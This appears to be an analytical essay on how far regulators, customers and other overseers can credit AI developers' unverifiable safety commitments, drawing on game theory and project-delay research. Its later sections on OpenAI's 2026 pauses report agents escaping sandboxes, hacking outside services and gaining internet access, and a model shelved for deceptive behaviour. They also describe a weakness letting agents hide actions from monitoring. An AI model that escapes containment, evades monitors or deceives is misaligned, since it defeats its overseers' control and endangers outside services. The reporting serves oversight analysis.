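# How much credit outside overseers should give AI developers' unverifiable safety schedules and commitments

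## What do AI developers promise about safety, and why can outsiders not check it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish promises about safety. Some are targets with dates, such as tighter security by next summer. Others are standing rules about when the company will test, restrict or withhold a model. An overseer is anyone outside the developer who has to decide how far to rely on these promises, such as a regulator, legislator, customer, insurer, investor or watchdog group. Overseers can rarely look inside the company to check whether it has kept a promise. They still have to decide how much credit to give it, which means estimating how likely the developer is to keep it and deciding how much to let depend on it.

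Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a safety schedule (a list of safety measures with target dates) called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal on the October 2026 list, with a target date of 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all the company's critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or machine. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.

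Outsiders learn a fair amount from that goal, because the measure is easy to picture, the date is close, and Anthropic promises to report whether it met the goal. But they don't learn which activities count as critical, what share of them the records cover today, or how often the AI reviewer would miss a real problem. The goal's heading also begins with "moving toward", so a half-built system could meet the goal on one reading and miss it on another. Outsiders would not have the facts to dispute whatever result Anthropic announced in January.

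### Four kinds of promise

The monitoring goal is a deliverable with a deadline, but some other deliverables in the same Roadmap are much easier to check. One is a policy proposal, due on 15 December 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Anyone can check online whether and when the proposal was published. Outsiders can also check a second policy goal, due a month later, on ways to control the pace of AI development, but only because it is so hard to fail. Anthropic will meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

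Some commitments are standing practices with no end date. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Outsiders can see when a report is published, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was in August. Anthropic also trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and promises to update the public text within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version. This promise is harder to check because it also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, and outsiders cannot see when the 90 days begin for those models.

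Conditional promises take the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects many of them. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Meta went further in its 2025 framework, promising to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk.

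The last kind of promise is a pledge of resources. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Business Standard) that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic announced it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Staff numbers measure effort, and outsiders who have this figure still don't know how many people did this work before, how long the reassigned employees will stay, or what they will finish before they leave.

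### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers put most of their conditional promises in a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The frameworks usually cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later.

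Twelve of those twenty had done so by December 2025, according to METR: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) assembled every public version of these documents in *Silent Revision*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai, among the signatories without a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have none either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the advocacy group and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies twice a year.

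The twelve documents differ a good deal. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. They were voluntary at first, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes similar provisions. Some companies have responded by publishing a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address the new legal requirements and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Overseers therefore need to check which document contains a promise, because regulators may be unable to enforce one that appears only in the voluntary document.

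### Commitments, goals and recommendations

A commitment is a statement by which a developer binds itself, whether or not the law enforces it. A goal is a public target that the developer says it may revise. Readers of safety documents have often treated the two as the same. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, distinguished them.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, and that a company that stopped alone to build safeguards would fall behind, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. It therefore divided its earlier promises into steps it would take alone and steps it would take only if other developers did too. In doing so, it dropped an implied pledge to pause.

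| Status | How far Anthropic binds itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Whatever rivals do | Keep safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as today's |
| Commitment that depends on competitors | Only in stated circumstances | Delay a highly capable model while Anthropic has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety argument |
| Goal | Revisable; Anthropic grades its own progress | The dated items on the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
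| Recommendation to the industry | Not binding on Anthropic alone | Security that could keep a state-backed attacker from stealing a model |

The division between firm plans and revisable goals is less clear in practice. The Roadmap presents "eyes on everything" as a goal that is "subject to change", but the policy's main table lists it among Anthropic's own plans, as something the company "will" achieve for the stage at which AI can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it will strive not to lower a goal merely because it failed to execute, but an outsider who sees a goal lowered has only the company's account of why.

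In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to favor it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep. This honesty helps overseers judge how much to rely on a promise, because the company has said how firmly it means it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same structure.

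### Why outsiders cannot check

Most of the relevant facts are private. Only people with access can establish whether the logs are complete or whether a filter stops the requests it should. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of developers, therefore defines an audit as work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such work is still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside checks on compliance with the frameworks as limited, partly because public information is scarce and nobody has standardised external audits.

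Even with access, outsiders would struggle to check vaguely worded commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The criteria are demanding for so young a field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do. Companies attached phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to their most important decisions, including pausing, and they often promised to develop a safeguard without specifying it. Anthropic's main security goal for July 2027 is also vague, since it is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that outsiders cannot see.

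Developers can also change the wording of their commitments. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that speeds up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that a later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, while the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. Across eight revisions for which developers published some account of what they had changed, a reader could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from that account. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed when the developer at least mentioned the general area. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently. An overseer should still keep a dated copy of any promise it means to rely on.

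Redaction is easier to justify than vagueness, because a full description of a company's defences would help people trying to get past them. SB 53 allows cuts for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for companies, adds that the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to much of its staff, who can object if the public version misleads. But version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy guarantees outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether each condition is met.

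That is one of many cases of self-grading in the Roadmap, in which the developer judges whether it has met its own goal. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the test was to be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic set the test, ran it, and announced in October that it had passed. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". The result may well be right, but it is informative only if Anthropic would also have published a failure.

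With conditional promises, overseers also have nothing to inspect until the condition is met. Until then, they can only predict how a company will behave under pressures it may not have faced before. The developer usually decides when the condition has been met, and can redefine it in the meantime. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, but Anthropic had updated that threshold by the August Risk Report. To apply its promise to delay while in the lead, Anthropic would also need clear evidence about what its competitors were about to build.

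A developer can do everything it promised and still fall short on safety. Anthropic says it can keep its safeguards rigorous but cannot assure a given level of effectiveness against attackers who adapt. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a related complaint about research into reading a model's internal workings and written reasoning: "detection is not prevention". An audit confirming that a monitoring system exists would not show whether it will catch a serious incident.

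### What depends on the answer

Legislators have to decide whether voluntary promises make a law unnecessary and, if not, how much of the law to base on them. American states have so far based a good deal of their law on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of bills up to June 2026, found that modest measures mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones stalled. Regulators then work with the documents developers send them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A regulator with the power to permit or block a release also has to decide whether a promised safeguard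 can stand in for one that already works.

A business that builds on a developer's model may inherit its failures, and an insurer that covers the business has to price them. Investors are newer to the question. Anthropic had only recently listed its shares when it announced the November delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the shares were up 8%, but one day's price is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the safety case. Hospitals, utilities and emergency planners may never buy anything from an AI developer, but they still have to decide how far to prepare for a safeguard failure.

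These decisions depend on different aspects of the same promise, so it helps to split the question of how much credit to give into four. Will the developer do what it promised at all? Will it do it on time? Will it do what the words say, or something smaller under the same name? And if it keeps the promise in full and on time, will the measure be enough for the overseer's purpose?

Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer thinks it 90% likely that Anthropic will build some version of its monitoring system. If it is built, she thinks it has a 70% chance of arriving on time, and if it arrives on time, a 70% chance of matching the published description. The probability that Anthropic keeps the promise as written is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. If she also gives such a system an even chance of catching the kind of sabotage she worries about, the probability she can plan on is about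 22%. She can reach this figure without thinking anyone is dishonest. A utility that can wait six months for the system may leave out the estimate for timing, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release on 2 January has to include it.

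## When is a promise that cannot be checked worth believing?

The overseer in that example based her 90% and 70% figures mostly on information from the company building the monitoring system. Economists have studied since the 1970s how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more than she does and wants something from her. They found that a self-interested speaker can still be informative, to a degree that depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge and how much a false statement would harm the speaker.

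### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much it can convey. In their model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose the sender is a developer, the receiver is an overseer, and the fact is the strength of a safeguard, from 0 (useless) to 1 (never fails). The overseer decides how heavily to rely on the safeguard, and she wants her reliance to match its strength. The developer wants to look safer than it is, so it wants her reliance to exceed the safeguard's strength by a certain amount, called the bias, b. With b = 0.05, a developer whose safeguard has a strength of 0.60 wants her to rely on it at 0.65.

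Such a developer cannot get an exact figure believed. If the overseer took announcements at face value, the developer would announce 0.65. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.05 from any announcement. The developer would then announce 0.70, she would have to subtract more, and the adjustments would never settle.

Vague categories can remain believable because a developer can exaggerate only by claiming a whole category higher. Suppose the only categories are "weak", "fair" and "strong". A developer whose safeguard is in the middle of the "fair" range would like customers to rely on it slightly more than they would if it were called "fair". Calling it "strong" would make them rely on it far more than the developer wants, and they would eventually blame the developer for a failure, so the developer does better to say "fair".

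The same reasoning fixes where the categories begin and end. In the standard worked case, every strength from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the reliance the overseer chooses and the reliance that side wanted. On hearing a category, the overseer relies on its midpoint. A developer exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the categories on either side, so the reliance it wants (the cut-off plus b) has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. For neighbouring cut-offs t0, t1 and t2, this gives

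t2 − t1 = (t1 − t0) + 4b

Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 1/20 the difference is 0.2, so three categories have widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These add up to 1 when w is about 0.13, which puts the cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth category would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Cut-offs | Part of the range the best message covers |
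|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | from 0.02 to 0.74 | 26% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 53% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

At a bias of 1/4, the developer has only one message left, and it conveys no information. The numbers of messages are upper limits, since less informative outcomes are always possible, including one in which the overseer ignores everything she hears and the developer has no reason to choose its words with care. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such categories exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

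An overseer cannot look up a developer's bias, b, so the general pattern matters more to her than the exact cut-offs. The best-sounding message always covers the widest range. With b = 1/20, "strong" covers every safeguard from just under the middle of the scale to the top, while "weak" covers only the bottom 13%. She therefore learns more when a developer admits its safeguards are weak than when it claims they are strong. If it uses a word like "robust", she should raise her estimate only to the middle of a broad range. She should still take such words into account, because three messages cut her average squared error by about four fifths compared with hearing nothing.

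The developer loses from this too. An overseer who understands the game isn't fooled on average, but she also can't respond to the real strength of a good safeguard. With b = 1/20, the developer's expected loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to reporting the exact truth. So even a company that would like to exaggerate would benefit from a way to prove its claims.

This assumes that too much trust also hurts the developer. If developers instead always want more reliance, however weak their safeguards, they will all send the best message available, and the overseer will learn nothing, no matter how detailed the messages are. So before she reads a safety statement, she should ask who would bear the loss if she believed it and it was wrong. A developer that would lose a large customer after a failure has some reason not to oversell the safeguard to that customer. If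 the harm would fall on strangers, the developer's assurances deserve less weight. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that messages become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

### What to make of silence

A developer can withhold an auditor's report or a test score that outsiders could reproduce, but it can't easily fake either one. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts cheap talk with this kind of communication, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom each published a founding analysis of it in 1981.

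If a developer has a verifiable safety score and won't publish it, an overseer should assume the worst. Suppose that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the overseer assumes any silent developer has an average score of 50. Every developer above 50 then has a reason to publish. Those still silent average 25, so the ones above 25 publish too, and the average falls again. This continues until only the worst developers are silent.

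That conclusion is too harsh when a developer may have a good reason to keep quiet, such as security. Suppose a quarter of developers have such a reason, whatever their scores. Out of every 100 developers, these 25 stay silent and average 50. Another 25 stay silent because they score below 33, and they average about 17. The silent group averages 33, so any developer that scores higher and is free to publish does so. Silence still lowers the overseer's estimate, from 50 to 33, but a developer with something to hide now benefits because the overseer cannot tell it apart from those with a good reason. If the reason does not explain why a particular fact is missing, the overseer can go back to assuming the worst. For instance, Anthropic's monitoring goal does not include the share of critical work that its records already cover, and it is hard to see how that percentage would help an attacker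 much.

People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on what they were shown. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory predicts. They also guessed fairly accurately how receivers would respond, and adjusted how much they withheld to match. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

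Overseers of AI developers seldom get such feedback, since they may never learn what a withheld figure was. A column about the experiment on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, argued that policymakers should help customers interpret a company's silence. An overseer can do some of this for herself by listing, before she opens a developer's report, the facts the company could prove at little risk. She can then see which ones are missing.

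### Reputation

Outsiders may later learn whether a developer met a dated goal, so such a goal is not quite cheap talk. A developer that expects to make more promises has a reason to keep this one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem. A receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They interact repeatedly, on matters of varying importance, and after each round she learns whether the message was true.

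Someone who means to deceive an overseer would gain little by lying at the first opportunity, because he would then lose the overseer's trust. He does better to tell the truth on small matters until a lie would gain him enough to justify losing his reputation. Suppose that publishing risk reports on time costs a developer $1 million, and that a record of punctuality raises by one percentage point the chance that a regulator will later take the company's word about a release worth $500 million. The record is then worth an expected $5 million, so the developer will pay for it whether or not it means to be honest about the release.

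Concern for its reputation can lead even an insincere developer to keep its promises for years, as long as future trust is worth more to it than what it could gain by breaking its word. The safety reports it delivers in that time may be useful to an overseer. But sincere and insincere developers build up the same record of small promises kept, so that record is weak evidence that a developer will keep a large one. AI safety promises vary in size in this way. Publication deadlines recur every few months, while a developer may face the decision to withhold a very profitable model only once. If it expected that model to put it far ahead of everyone else, it might think it no longer needed to be believed.

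### Costly signals

To learn about the large promise, an overseer needs to see the developer do something that an insincere company would not do. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how such acts work. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but education is easier for able people. If the difference is large enough, only able people will get a degree, and employers can pay graduates more even if the degree taught them nothing useful.

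A developer might, for example, let outside testers attack its safeguards and publish what they find. Suppose any developer would gain $100 million from being trusted. If the tests cost a careful company $20 million in staff time and a careless one $150 million because it has many faults to repair, only the careful company would volunteer. If the tests cost each of them $20 million, both would volunteer, and the overseer would learn nothing from that. A signal therefore has to cost an insincere company more than a sincere one, or benefit it less, and a high cost alone does not show that either is true.

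Political scientists took up the idea to explain how governments make threats and promises believable. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one version to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state could gain credibility by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs, which means taking an expensive step in advance, such as mobilising troops. A leader who ties his hands makes a public commitment and suffers only if he backs down, when his own voters will punish him.

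A developer that delays a model loses money, and an overseer can infer what sort of company would accept that loss. But the loss is a sunk cost, so it doesn't make the company's next promise easier to keep. A public commitment ties the developer's hands by changing its later incentives, but only if customers, staff or, where a law applies, a court will notice a breach and respond. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. An overseer can't assume the same of developers, because she often can't see whether a company has incurred the cost it claims.

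Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more forms and tested all four in experiments. Each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high. Reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start and may later recover, could do so even when they were low. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023.

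| Signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only on breaking the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, in a series of payments | Lasting verification; accounting for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible cost | At the start, with a chance to earn it back | Investment in models that people can interpret |

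One of CSET's industry examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which CSET classed as an installment cost. But a company gives up little by holding back a product that isn't ready, and outsiders can't easily judge whether it is. CSET also warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they don't understand the technology well enough.

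### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI took several actions against its own immediate interests that overseers could interpret. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra.

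On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which feedback shapes a model's behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

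Outsiders could not observe the pause and learned its length only afterwards. A company can say it made a sacrifice whether or not it did, so the statement is weak evidence unless someone can confirm it. An outright lie would have been risky, because many employees would have known. They could not have objected to a generous description of a narrow pause, though OpenAI was fairly open about how narrow it was. OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

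The cost is also hard to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power needed to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate leaves out the pause. The most informative figure is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. This is an installment cost, which the company could quietly stop paying. Delay may also bring rewards that offset its cost. Anthropic's shares, for example, rose after it announced its November delay.

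Even knowing exactly how much OpenAI lost by pausing would not settle how much credit the pause deserves, because a company with no interest in keeping safety promises might have paused too. Agents had got into OpenAI's own research systems, and any business would stop to repair those. OpenAI also had political reasons to look restrained. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, carried a report that members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In the same newsletter, OpenAI called for California to require monitoring during training. Such a rule would bind OpenAI, but it would also impose on its rivals a burden that OpenAI already bore.

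The restrictions on Astra are better evidence than the emergency shutdown. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to act when a model reached the critical level, and it applied the rule because, it said, it "cannot rule out" the danger. A developer looking for a way round its promise could have waited for proof. It is less clear how fully OpenAI kept the promise. Some Astra training that met the new security rules continued, and reports differ on what the framework required. Forlini described it as requiring a pause in development, whereas Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as requiring OpenAI to slow down until the right safeguards were in place.

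An admission of danger is normally more believable than a reassurance, because it goes against what the speaker wants people to think. But when an AI developer warns that its model may be dangerously good at hacking, it also advertises how capable the model is. Investors disagree about whether such warnings do more to hurt the developer or to promote it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings, which suggests that they thought the warnings were bad for business. Another Anthropic investor found the warnings credible.

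OpenAI also explained its new safeguards and its training pause differently. In August it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. In September it said that it had paused training "after the recent Hugging Face incident" and that this put into action its commitment to slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. The statements are compatible because they concern different measures. But an overseer would predict different behaviour from a company that stops when its own tests cross a threshold than from one that stops after an accident the whole industry has heard about.

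OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It restarted on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone relying on the pause could not know it had ended.

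The October announcement included some unflattering facts. OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents had escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. The company said it had fixed the faults they found. A day earlier, METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An overseer could therefore be more confident that the faults had existed than that they had been fixed.

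### The shelved model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to observe than a pause in training, because customers can see whether a model is on sale. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 September that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributed the news to *The New York Times*. CSET notes that not all signals are intentional, and an act can be better evidence when the company did not stage it for an audience. Whether that applies here depends on how the story reached the press.

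Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some sales over several weeks, but the company did not lose its place in the market for long, because it soon released a successor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gone on sale in October, customers would have had an upgrade between 17 and 47 days sooner, depending on the date. In the meantime, OpenAI could still sell the original GPT-6 Astra. By the company's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the original on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the new model as the one for customers' "hardest projects".

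Commercial caution could also explain why OpenAI held the model back. A model that deceives its users is a poor product for professional work, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face one would have been expensive. A reckless company might still have released it, since customers can take a while to notice dishonesty and rivals were selling their own models. So the decision should raise an overseer's estimate that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests when a replacement is a few weeks away. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that is safe enough for paying customers but dangerous to other people, if no replacement were coming soon.

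## How often have suppliers in other industries over-promised, and why?

AI developers began setting deadlines for safety work only recently, so few of those deadlines have passed. Builders, software companies and carmakers have announced delivery dates for decades, and researchers have compared many of those dates with what happened. An overseer can use these records as reference classes, meaning sets of comparable past promises with known outcomes.

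Suppose a supplier promises to deliver in 12 months and takes 18. It may have honestly believed it could finish in 12, in which case better information about past projects would have helped. Or it may have expected to take 18 and said 12 to win the contract. That supplier already had the information, so the buyer has to penalize exaggeration. A less obvious possibility is that several suppliers made honest guesses, some too long and some too short, and the buyer chose the shortest. In that case, the buyer has to adjust for having selected the shortest estimate. A count of late deliveries cannot distinguish these causes, because all three produce the same record.

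### Sincere optimism

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people know that most projects like theirs ran late, yet feel confident that their own will go to plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students finishing an honours thesis at a Canadian university. An interviewer phoned the students and asked each for a best estimate of when they would submit, and for a second date that assumed everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

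Four students had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of all 37 students submitted by their best-estimate date, and slightly under half by their worst-case date.

The students might have given early dates to impress the interviewer. To test this, Buehler and his colleagues told some students in a second experiment that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. In this experiment and a third, they also asked the students how certain they were of finishing on time.

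| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Average confidence | Finished by own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | not asked | 30% |
| School assignment (second experiment) | 5.8 | 10.7 | 74% | 37% |
| Task outside school, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 70% | 43% |
| School assignment (third experiment) | 6.0 | 7.1 | 84% | 44% |

The averages in days leave out tasks the students never reported finishing, so the real delays were longer. An overseer could question a developer's staff and correctly conclude that they believe in their date, but still learn little about whether they will meet it.

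The third experiment suggests why people who have often been late stay confident. Students spoke their thoughts aloud while making their predictions. On average, 71% of the thoughts were about how they would get the work done, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. When students explained why they had once finished something late, they gave more temporary and specific causes than they did for a friend's lateness, so their own delays seemed less likely to recur.

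Outsiders think more about the past when they make predictions, but they can be too pessimistic. In another experiment, students had a week or two to complete a one-hour computer exercise. They expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Buehler and his colleagues showed other students these predictions, along with the first group's plans, their past completion times or both. These observers expected the work to take 8.5 days, an overestimate of 1.7 days, while the first group had underestimated by 1.3. Optimistic predictions can still be informative. In the thesis study, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who gave later dates generally did finish later. An overseer who expects every developer to be late should therefore still pay attention to which one gives the later date.

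The students met deadlines set by someone else much more often than they met their own predictions. In the second experiment, 62 students had an outside deadline for a school assignment, and 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. The deadlines were more generous, averaging 12.9 days against 5.9 for the predictions, but the students' finishing times also tracked the deadlines closely. A reporting date fixed by law is closer to an outside deadline, while the dates on Anthropic's Roadmap are closer to the students' predictions, because the company chose them and may revise them.

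These percentages don't apply directly to an AI company, which has managers, budgets and records of its earlier projects. But the bias isn't limited to students. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites evidence of it in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

### Deliberate overstatement

Large organisations with professional planners do badly too. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has assembled a database of more than 16,000 of them from over 20 fields and 136 countries. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, it goes back to 1910 and includes Olympic Games and nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg and his co-author Dan Gardner summarised the results for the Next Big Idea Club:

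| Outcome | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On budget | nearly 48% |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the expected benefits | 0.5% |

Of the projects that stayed within budget, fewer than one in five also finished on time. Of those that did both, only about one in 17 delivered the expected benefits. An overseer who checked only the cost and the completion date would have passed many projects that disappointed their users. These figures do not show how far the projects missed their targets, so they are better evidence that plans fail than of how much to discount them.

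Flyvbjerg attributes this record partly to optimism and partly to strategic misrepresentation. He argues that many promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to get their projects approved. Approval then goes to the projects that look best on paper, and a promoter who gives honest figures may lose to one who doesn't. The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) reports that in Flyvbjerg's data businesses misjudge costs and risks as often as government agencies do. That doesn't settle how much of the error is deliberate, because managers inside a company also compete for money and may have the same motive to misstate their figures.

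Construction is an imperfect guide to AI safety work. A builder who promises a bridge knows that bridges can be built, but a developer who promises a reliable way to detect a deceptive AI model may not know whether one exists. Overseers should expect such research to be less predictable than building. Other items on a safety schedule involve little research. Keeping central records of a company's work is closer to an ordinary computing project, and publishing a policy proposal is closer to writing a thesis. Overseers would do better to choose a reference class for each item than to apply one figure to the whole schedule.

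Software companies often announce products long before they are ready, and people in the industry call a product that arrives very late or never "vaporware". In a 2001 study, Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao found that of 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, as many as 47% came out more than three months late.

Some of those companies had probably misjudged the work, and others may never have believed their dates. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, a theoretical paper, considers an established firm whose rival is deciding whether to develop the same product. Announcing early can build demand, but the firm may also announce untruthfully to scare the rival off. If companies were late only because software is hard to write, they should be no later when a rival is about to enter the market than when none is. If they were exaggerating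 on purpose, their dates should be least reliable when a false date would help them most. One missed date is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a long series of dates or a company's internal emails might be.

AI developers could have a similar motive, with legislators in place of the rival. A company that hopes to avoid a law has a reason to publish an impressive schedule while legislators are debating a bill. But the legislators may have asked for the schedule, so the timing of one announcement is weak evidence of this motive. An overseer would have stronger grounds for suspicion if a developer repeatedly set more ambitious goals when a bill was close to passing and let them slip after it failed.

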